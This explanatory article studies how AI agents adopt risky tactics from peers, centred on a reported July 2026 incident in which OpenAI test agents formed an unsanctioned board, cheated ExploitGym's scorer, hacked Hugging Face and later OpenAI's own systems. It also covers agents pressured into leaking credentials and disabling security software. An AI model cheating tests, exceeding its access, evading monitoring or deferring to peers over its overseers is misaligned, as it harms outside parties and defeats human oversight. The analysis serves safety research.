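# How AI agents pick up risky tactics from other agents in shared teams

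## What it means for one agent to pick up a tactic from another

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where they can often see what the others have written or done. Sometimes one agent adopts another's tactic, which may be something its operators would never have approved, such as a way to cheat on a test, get around a rule or break into a computer. In the most prominent case, in July 2026, about 700 agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing met on an unsanctioned message board and then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

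The claim that one agent picked up an attack from another is causal, and testing it requires a few definitions.

### Agents and the channels they share

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as such a model with two layers of software around it, a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans and writes out an action, and the harness performs the action and returns the result as new text. The scaffold supplies the tools, memory and services that the actions use. An operator can start many copies from one specification, and each running copy is a separate agent with its own record of what it has done.

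Under the same study's definition, several agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect one another's actions or knowledge, even if they never converse. A shared channel is anything that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a message board, a code repository or a memory file. An agent's peers are the other agents whose actions or messages it can see but that have no formal authority over it.

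Some operators build these channels on purpose. In an experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 45 agents a machine each and a common forum to hunt for software flaws. Such designs were still rare in ordinary business in mid-2026, judging by the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted. More often, agents working for different people in one organisation encountered each other in a shared document, calendar or codebase. Other channels are unplanned. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face made theirs from the cache of a software store that they needed only for installing packages.

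Before each step, the harness gives the model a single text, called the context, containing the instructions, the record of earlier steps and the result of the latest action. If that action opened a file in which a peer had described a shortcut, the description is now in the context with the user's instructions, and the next action can depend on both. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

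Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, put the effect in mathematical terms. Take one block of the network with weights W, a context C that includes a passage Y, and the piece of text x that the block is processing. If T stands for the block's output, there is a change in the weights, ΔW, for which

T with weights W, given C and x = T with weights W + ΔW, given C without Y, and x.

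Reading the passage with the old weights therefore gives the same output as skipping it with slightly different ones. This weight change is a mathematical equivalent that the computer never carries out. It differs from one x to the next and no longer applies once the passage leaves the context. In this sense, a peer's note can act like a brief bit of training. The theorem doesn't establish how strongly a particular note acts, since it covers a cake recipe as well as a cheat, and the experiments behind it only had networks learn simple linear functions.

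When a run (one attempt at a task) ends, the agent loses its context, but anything it saved to a shared file remains. The next agent to open the file reads it into a fresh context, so it can pick up a tactic from a run that has already ended.

### Ability and willingness

An agent's operational ceiling is the most difficult or most harmful thing it actually does in a given setting. The agent's ability and willingness both limit this ceiling.

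An agent's capability uplift is what it can do with its peers' findings and tools that it could not do alone. For example, an agent trying to speed up a slow database query may not know about a quirk that makes the database ignore its index. Without that knowledge, it will fail however many times it tries. A peer's note about the quirk would remove that obstacle.

Willingness is how likely an agent is to use a tactic it already knows how to use, measured as the share of runs in which it does so. The term implies nothing about feelings or intentions. Almost any coding agent can mark a failing test as "skip" so that the test suite passes while the fault stays in the code, so whether it does this has little to do with skill.

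Tests of AI systems have mostly measured ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for also measuring propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. In its example, a system with strong communication skills is less likely to succeed at persuasion if it has little tendency to manipulate. Someone who saw only the poor result might conclude that the system lacked the ability. It is similarly easy to assume, mistakenly, that an agent is unable to attack because it never has.

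In a group, the two limits can also apply to different agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a person split a malicious task between two models. A capable model with strict safeguards did the parts that were hard but looked innocent, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards did the parts that the first would have refused. Hammond and colleagues also warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". They called the discussion of such emergent behaviour speculative, and they then knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on language models.

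### Five things that look alike

If six of ten agents working on one codebase skip the same failing test, it could have happened in at least five different ways.

The agents may have copied a peer. In that case, one skipped the test, and others read its change in the repository and did the same when they would otherwise have repaired the code. "Tactic contagion" is a convenient descriptive label for this, not a settled technical term. The nearest term in the research literature is "misalignment contagion", which Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) coined in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* for undesirable behaviour that spreads between models as they interact. That term is broader because it covers a general drift in a model's traits as well as the adoption of a particular trick.

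Agents may also use the same tactic without having copied it from each other. Agents that run on the same model and face the same problem tend to do the same thing, and when several reach a tactic independently, this is parallel invention. The matches can be exact. When Anthropic started a group of agents at the same moment on building a game, 18 out of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Since even names and titles can match without contact between agents, a matching tactic is weak evidence of contact. The obvious check is to run the agents separately and count how many still skip the test.

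A third possibility is that another agent told them to use the tactic. Reid and colleagues say that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as if someone with authority had approved it, which they list as a risk factor. This tendency is called deference, and it can lead an agent to skip a test when assigned to, even if it has never seen a peer skip one. In the Hugging Face attack, a single coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, so some of what looks like imitation there may be obedience. If deference is the cause, the remedy is to set rules about which agents may instruct which others.

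Retaliation can also look like one agent picking up a tactic from another. Anthropic had three copies of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and none aware at first of the others. The agents interfered with each other's work, soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction, and began to sabotage one another with escalating force. Each was responding to damage to its own work, but a count of the sabotage alone would make the tactic appear to spread from agent to agent. Agents with compatible goals would not have had that reason to use sabotage, however often they saw it.

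Finally, the agents may have read a message whose content causes them to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to spread it. They built theirs by automated trial and error, keeping the versions that spread best, and planted each one in the instructions of a single member of a six-agent coding team. In one run, the idea was a devotion to whales. The first agent could only send direct messages, but the others were soon planning an underwater listening project and writing it into their memory files. A skipped test doesn't prompt agents to pass it on, so if it spreads, it does so because other agents find it useful or think it is acceptable.

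These histories can mix within a single incident. One agent might invent a cheat and assign it to a second agent, and a third agent might copy it from the repository.

### The exposure effect

We can't tell from a log of the six agents which history is true, because the log doesn't show what they would have done if no peer had skipped the test. The exposure effect provides that comparison. It is the rate at which agents use a tactic after seeing a peer use it, minus the rate among agents that did not see it. Both groups have the same model, instructions and task, and chance decides which agents see the peer.

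Without that last condition, the figure can be badly misleading. Suppose 20 out of 100 agents search folders that their task does not require and find a peer's account of a cheat. Fifteen of those 20 (75%) then cheat, compared with four of the other 80 (5%). The agents that searched may be the ones that would have cheated anyway, so the gap could be a selection effect, a false appearance of influence caused by differences between the agents that saw the account and those that didn't.

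When a peer uses a tactic, it shows other agents how to do it and also sets an example. Even a fair comparison of two groups combines these effects, but a third group can separate them. In the following hypothetical experiment, 300 similar agents are randomly assigned to three groups of 100.

| What the agents see | Agents that use the tactic |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the tactic | 10 |
| The technique, in a neutral manual | 30 |
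| A peer using the same technique | 40 |

The exposure effect is 30 percentage points (40 minus 10). Information accounts for 20 of those points (30 minus 10), and the peer's example accounts for the other 10 (40 minus 30).

The 20 points roughly reflect ability and the 10 roughly reflect willingness, but the split is not exact. A manual may remind an agent of an option that it knew but would not have considered, and a peer's success also shows that the tactic works in this setting. A careful experimenter would put that information in the manual too. The groups are also small. With 100 agents in each, the usual 95% margin on the last 10 points is about 13 points either way, so this experiment could not rule out that the example had no effect. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 700 agents per group.

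Social psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction in people between following others because they may know better (informational conformity) and following them to fit in (normative conformity). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on a question with no right answer, whether a group should display apples or bananas in a room. Each model had a stated preference and was told that its peers favoured the other fruit. Putting the model's name on its vote made four of the six more likely to switch, and adding that the vote would count in a later evaluation raised switching in five. So did telling the model that its peers had seen the room and knew more about it. Models can evidently respond to both kinds of influence, at least when little is at stake.

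Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, come closer to comparing a manual with a peer. They gave models sets of eight pieces of reckless advice, on finance or extreme sports, and then asked unrelated questions. The same advice appeared either as an assistant's replies, in a pattern for the model to continue, or as documents to consult. On one of Google's Gemini models, presenting the advice as replies raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30 percentage points for finance and almost 32 for sports, while with documents the rate stayed below 1%. Several other models showed no gap. The experiment measured answers rather than actions, and the model was continuing the assistant's role, not observing a separate agent. Still, it is good evidence that the same information can have very different effects depending on whether a model sees it as conduct or as reference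 material, and that the difference varies greatly between models.

### Three accounts of the cause

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, finds signs of three causes in the Hugging Face attack (Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). One is that seeing peers use a tactic makes an agent more willing to use one it already knew. Another is that peers' findings and tools let an agent do things it could not have done alone. The third is that the agents were already alike and already inclined to use such tactics, so they would have arrived at much the same ones separately, or met only because each was already looking for a way to cheat. More than one of these causes can be present, and much of the disagreement is about how much each contributed.

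## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Arguments for all three causes draw on the attack that OpenAI's agents mounted on Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-documented case of agents picking up a tactic from one another. Most of the detail comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the other with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after OpenAI let them examine its records.

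### The test and the agents

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test's creators had published it on 11 May, according to a chronology by the blogger Willison (2026). Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to turn that flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a "flag", a secret string stored on the target machine. The instructions told agents that only attacks using the specified flaw would count.

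ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, because a program can contain a flaw that nobody could use to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models had never produced a correct flag for 198 of the tasks (22%) in any of their attempts. If the creators are right, at least 269 tasks are impossible, so the models must have submitted correct flags for at least 71 tasks that they could not have solved as intended. Cheating could account for the difference, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and not how the agent had obtained it. The creators' estimate may also be too high.

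OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work, to see what the models could do without them. It meant the agents to work alone. Each ran in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet. But they could all install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally, which did not keep one user's activity separate from another's.

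METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The research model was similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things.

### Earlier message boards

Agents had used the package store to communicate before July. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started adding their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the store, partly by using information from the notes. A month later, they had administrator rights over the store.

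OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents took the store out of service. Security staff discovered the break-in and rebuilt the store, which erased every message on the board. However, the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report. The tests resumed on 7 July.

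Because of the rebuild, the agents that started on 7 July could not have learned anything from the old messages, but they may still have had habits from training. The research model was trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the July agents more likely to think of using the store as a board.

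### From one message to 1,200 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents over the following days, some with budgets that let them run for several days. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help by writing a message as a folder name in the store. OpenAI's chronology puts the first entry on the board at 16:01 that day, but the two times probably refer to different events. METR reports that the agent discovered it could create folders, and made some as tests, about seven hours before it used one to send a message.

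Three hours after that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The board grew partly because OpenAI started new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which included many of the later arrivals. The 1,200 agents that used the board were a small minority of all those running. OpenAI withheld the exact total, but even if it had launched only 20,000 agents, just 6% of them would have used the board. The participation rates in this case therefore apply to agents that had already found the board, most of them while stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

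Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have been enough to pass, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they organised large joint projects to disguise the cheat or tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, mainly because agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

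The first step came at about 09:40 on 10 July, when an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. For the rest of the day, some agents tried to open accounts or asked for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, others went unanswered, and Hugging Face's systems rejected some agents as bots.

### The adoption curve of 11 July

The attack became the board's main activity the next day. METR had to reconstruct many of the times from clues in the agents' records. When it tested the method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although a few estimates outside the test may be off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough for a sequence of events that took most of a day.

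| Time on 11 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to release private data |
| Soon after | A second agent reproduces the result and posts it on the board |
| 05:04 | Agents post live credentials for Hugging Face's own systems |
| About 06:00 | The share of agents taking part starts to climb steeply |
| 08:00–09:00 | Joining peaks, with about 100 agents starting in this hour |
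| About 12:00 | Activity jumps as agents try to gain deeper access |
| About 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |

METR's main figure for this period covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In a group of 533, that is an increase from roughly 107 agents to at least 480, so around 370 agents that had been doing something else joined the attack.

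The four-hour rule excludes agents that arrived once the attack was under way and might have been drawn to the board by it. The 533 are therefore better evidence of agents changing course than the total of about 700 participants, which includes roughly 200 later arrivals. Those agents also joined very quickly. The 700 were 58% of the agents that used the board that week. That share is lower than 90% presumably because many agents had finished before the attack or arrived as it was ending.

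METR counted an agent as taking part if a language model reading the transcripts flagged it for attacking Hugging Face or clearly preparing to, such as by searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials. This is how a fifth of the agents could count as participants before any of them had a working way in. The 480 agents counted did not necessarily all break into servers, and some may have joined only briefly. Still, the messages suggest a shift on a similar scale. By 16:00 most communication on the board was about the attack, as were around 90% of the messages that METR's classifier rated most important.

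The timing is good evidence that the technique itself spread from agent to agent. Credentials had been on the board for 19 hours and had drawn in no more than about a fifth of the agents. The steep rise came only after one agent found a technique that worked and another reproduced and posted it. Hundreds of agents, most of them busy with other projects, are very unlikely to have discovered the same unknown weakness separately within a few hours.

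It is much harder to tell why they used it. A single post gave other agents a method, proof that it worked and the example of a peer using it. A third agent soon posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work, so some agents may have been following assignments. All 533 had already spent at least four hours on a board largely devoted to cheating. The rise could therefore reflect greater willingness, greater ability or a group that was ready to attack as soon as it could.

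The rise of 70 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of seeing the post, because there was no similar group of agents on a board without it. Other things changed over the same hours. For example, agents used up their budgets, and further discoveries made the attack more promising. Some of the 370 might have turned to Hugging Face without the post, though probably not so many so quickly.

Some of what agents shared on the board spread less widely. Only about 7% of the transcripts showed use of a shared technique for falsifying records, though METR thinks this figure is probably somewhat too low.

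The attack had faded by 13 July, perhaps because many agents had stopped running rather than because they had lost interest. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of them stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators were gone by early that day. METR suspects that an outside process killed the runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

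### A second break-in on 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, after they had also broken into more of OpenAI's systems.

In one run on 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model searched the package store. They found key material and code that agents from the earlier incident had left in areas anyone could read. They used these to regain administrator access to the store, and then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

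This case shows more clearly than the events of 11 July how a capability can outlast the agents that created it. The later agents could use the files without exchanging messages with the earlier ones or running on the same model. But the case is weaker evidence about whether agents make others more willing to break in. OpenAI does not report what the later agents were trying to do when they found the files, and agents searching a package store for keys may already have been planning a break-in.

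Harmless practices also spread through what earlier agents left behind. On 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the same practice. METR did not investigate further because this happened after the period OpenAI had asked it to study.

A security alert at 12:03 on 19 July led OpenAI to the activity, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. They later disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The next day OpenAI compared findings with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the stolen credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. The matching address is useful evidence because it comes partly from Hugging Face's records, whereas nearly everything else about the agents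 comes from OpenAI's.

### What METR could and could not check

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and was able to trace 99 of them to their authors. Some transcripts had gaps, but METR estimates that the set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable.

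The interpretation of what the agents were doing is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read, so the researchers left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One, for example, did not say explicitly that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it submitted code to Hugging Face under a misleading description. Sol was also one of the models in the attack. METR saw no sign that it had deliberately misled the researchers, but could not rule this out. These problems affect the accounts of agents' motives more than the basic counts, but the adoption curve also depends on Sol's judgement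 of which agents took part.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Knowing how the behaviour arose in training would have helped most in judging whether the agents were already inclined to attack.

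OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except in the places it marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The marked gaps include some details of how OpenAI trained the research model and how many agents it launched, which would help compare the agents on the board with those that never found it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It acknowledged that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

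The most serious limitation is that METR could not run the research model. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" (OpenAI, 2026, update of 28 July), and it told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the most informative experiment, which would have been to give the same model the same tasks with a board, without one, and with a board that lacked the crucial post.

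### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first revealed the message board on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR says the talk also covered the boards agents had used in training since May and the break-ins at OpenAI after 13 July. OpenAI's technical report gave a much fuller chronology three weeks later. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI drew on METR's findings when writing it, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

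OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's answers, while METR thinks most agents were more interested in the scorer.

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from other agents. The first three point to tendencies that the research model had before July. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they had no permission to explore. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Only the fourth pattern concerns peer influence, and OpenAI supports it with examples from the agents' reasoning and messages. OpenAI does not estimate how much each pattern contributed.

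OpenAI also argues that the test conditions were unusual. After the incident, it built a new test to measure how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result and describes some of the experiments behind it as preliminary. But if the result is even roughly right, the 90% figure applies to agents with few safeguards on a very difficult hacking test, and we should not expect the same rate from a team of agents in an ordinary office.

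The company accepts that it missed warnings. It had programs that could monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### California's lawsuit

Those missed warnings are now relevant to a lawsuit. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure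 in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices. OpenAI's own chronology gives this claim some support, since staff had seen agents using a message board in May and again in June. Staff could have expected agents to communicate without expecting hundreds of them to attack another company, but the June break-in had already shown that agents would use what they shared to compromise a system.

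The attorney general also describes the attack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

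## The case that peers change what an agent is willing to do

Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, possibly because others had already joined. In the strongest version of this argument, Anderson says that agents reasoned they should continue the attack because their peers had begun it, and that the behaviour seems to have spread through the group as a result. On this view, the group behaved worse than its members would have alone.

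Suppose that in a group of ten agents, one attacks unprompted, another attacks after seeing one peer do so, another after seeing two, and so on. All ten end up attacking, although nine would have held back on their own. If the agent that needed to see one peer attack needed to see two instead, only the first agent would attack. Testing the agents one at a time would reveal exactly one attacker in either group.

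Anderson also cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did as a single agent. Contact with the group may make each agent behave worse, or the group may be better understood as an agent in its own right, with lower standards than its members.

Anderson says agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may mainly have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. Anderson also says it is unclear how strongly the behavior spread. The essay came out the same day as METR's report and relied largely on OpenAI's earlier conference talk.

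### The reasons agents gave

METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is the most direct evidence for Anderson's argument, but it is one agent's remark, and the agent also cited the impossibility of the task as a reason. METR doesn't say how many agents reasoned this way.

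It examined the motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. Its analysis agents tagged every motive they found in each transcript.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
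| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the machine they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or nearly four per agent. The analysis also lists a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the tags closely, so small differences between the rows mean little.

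The motive counts could understate peer influence, because the tags describe what agents hoped to gain. There was no tag for thinking that the attack was acceptable because others were doing it. The motives that most clearly involve other agents are assignment and helping peers, and between 25 and 46 of the 100 agents had at least one of them, depending on how much the two overlap. Most agents had neither, but an agent that wanted information about the scorer might still have held back if it had been alone.

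Agents' interest in the scorer also came partly from peers. OpenAI reports that in many cases, agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag, because they mistakenly believed the scorer would reject it. Agents repeated this belief to one another on the board. Without it, some might have submitted the flag and stopped. Peers can therefore lead an agent to attack by giving it a mistaken reason, even if they don't make the attack seem more acceptable.

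Some of the clearest signs of influence come from decisions that could make an agent fail its own task. Several projects on the board needed an agent to run an experiment that would probably make its task impossible to complete. Organisers recruited agents that had little of their budget left, and some needed persuading. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the group and decided to go ahead, but METR is not certain that it did.

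In this case the agent was reluctant at first and agreed after a peer messaged it, though it expected no benefit to its own score. It also thought it had little to lose, because it had already seen the flag by illegitimate means and believed this would disqualify it. Agreeing to this kind of sacrifice is different from agreeing to harm an outsider, so the case shows that peers could change an agent's decision, but not that they could persuade it to take part in an attack.

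### Doubts and silence

The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. In samples of 10–30 transcripts, METR found that the agents often described their own or others' behaviour as unintended, and it saw no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another had the access to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. METR found a few others that made small changes for ethical reasons but continued the attack.

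Agents rarely considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it, and none of them alerted a human. According to METR's analysis agents, some agents regarded reporting as outside their task, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, including one that found a private key exposed in logs and called for urgent containment.

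This silence is alarming, but it isn't good evidence that peers made the agents less willing to speak up. They might have been just as silent alone, since the test gave them no user to talk to, as one of the agents pointed out in its reasoning. Showing that peers had an effect would require a comparison with similar agents that came across the same misconduct without belonging to the group.

### Evidence, excuse or authority

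If peers did make agents more willing to attack, they could have done so in at least three ways. One is that an agent may take a peer's act as evidence that the act is acceptable. If it is unsure whether the rules allow something and sees peers do it without anyone stopping them, it may conclude that the rules probably allow it.

An agent can reasonably treat a peer's action as evidence that the rules allow it, but it is easy to give that evidence too much weight. Suppose an agent starts at even odds that an action is allowed, and thinks a peer is twice as likely to take the action if it is allowed as if it is forbidden. Seeing one peer take it should move the odds to 2 to 1. Seeing five peers who decided independently should move them to 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if the five peers are copies of one model that reason in the same way, the other four add little evidence beyond the first, so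 the odds should stay close to 2 to 1. An agent that counts the copies separately will be far too confident that the action is allowed.

Models give too much weight to consensus on questions of fact. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Anthropic says its models understand in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence but don't apply this unless prompted.

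It is less clear that the Hugging Face agents made this mistake. They knew the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. They may have inferred from their peers' example that nobody would stop them, but they evidently did not conclude that they had permission.

An agent that already wants something, and recognises that getting it would break a rule, can also use a peer's act as an excuse to go ahead. Fraud investigators call this rationalisation when people do it. People reconcile misconduct with their view of themselves by playing down the harm, blaming others or appealing to a higher purpose. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by agents, adapts this idea by scoring an agent's written reasoning separately from its actions. An agent can fully understand its situation and justify itself coherently while still doing the wrong thing, and many of the Hugging Face agents did roughly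 that.

This fits Anderson's caveat, and it would make peers less important, because an agent that only needs an excuse can find another one. For example, OpenAI quotes an agent that, without mentioning its peers, described the attack as arguably unauthorised and possibly risky, then dismissed the worry with the words "Yet goal solution".

Finally, agents may look to the group for permission that a person would normally give. Agents on the board used notices such as HOLD, GO and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work, and some came to treat the notices as rules about what they were allowed to do. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service. It reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because there was no hold on them and nothing on the board forbade using them. Another proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went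 ahead when nobody did.

OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. A peer then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents that don't question each other's goals could be manipulated.

The best evidence that agents treat peers as authorities is a case in which a peer refused permission. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset through an account it had found on a hacked machine. It suspected that this would be improper and asked the board for consent or a veto. A peer vetoed the email on ethical grounds, and the agent appears to have dropped the idea. According to the reasoning that METR quotes, the veto came from the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first working technique. An agent that wanted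 only an excuse probably would not have asked first and then accepted a refusal. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have encouraged them to treat a peer's word as permission.

These mechanisms call for different remedies. A clear statement of the rules should help an agent that is unsure of them, but it would do little for one that knows the rules and is looking for an excuse to break them. An agent that treats the group as the authority needs a way to reach someone who has real authority.

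### Persuasion and shared rules in other settings

In other experiments, peers changed an agent's decision more directly. In *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026), Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, set up a fictional firm in which one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed and published them. A malicious user asked for a post containing a system's login details and claimed that management had approved it. The reviewer refused, calling this an extreme security vulnerability. The writer replied that management had made a business decision that was "above our pay grade", and the reviewer gave in. When a filter blocked the post, the agents sometimes looked for ways to disguise the password.

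The reviewer could already publish the post, so only its willingness changed. However, Irregular had made the reviewer easy to persuade. It told the reviewer to accept posts without much criticism because the writer was "an exceptional author", and told the writer not to stop until the post was published. The winning argument came from the user and the writer only passed it on, so the reviewer might have given in just as readily if the user had made the argument directly. The agents refused to complete the task in most runs, and Irregular gives no exact rates.

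In another of Irregular's scenarios, a lead agent sent an analyst agent to fetch information from a restricted page. When the analyst reported that it had no access, the lead agent invented an emergency, said that the board was furious, and ordered it to exploit any weakness it could find. The analyst then broke in. It was responding to pressure from a superior rather than a peer's example, and the lead agent's own instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" Irregular also tested an agent that worked alone on a backup server. When its instructions stressed that downloads were urgent, it sometimes tried to disable the server's security software, and in one run it succeeded. Agents can evidently take such steps without a partner, though a partner can also pressure them into it.

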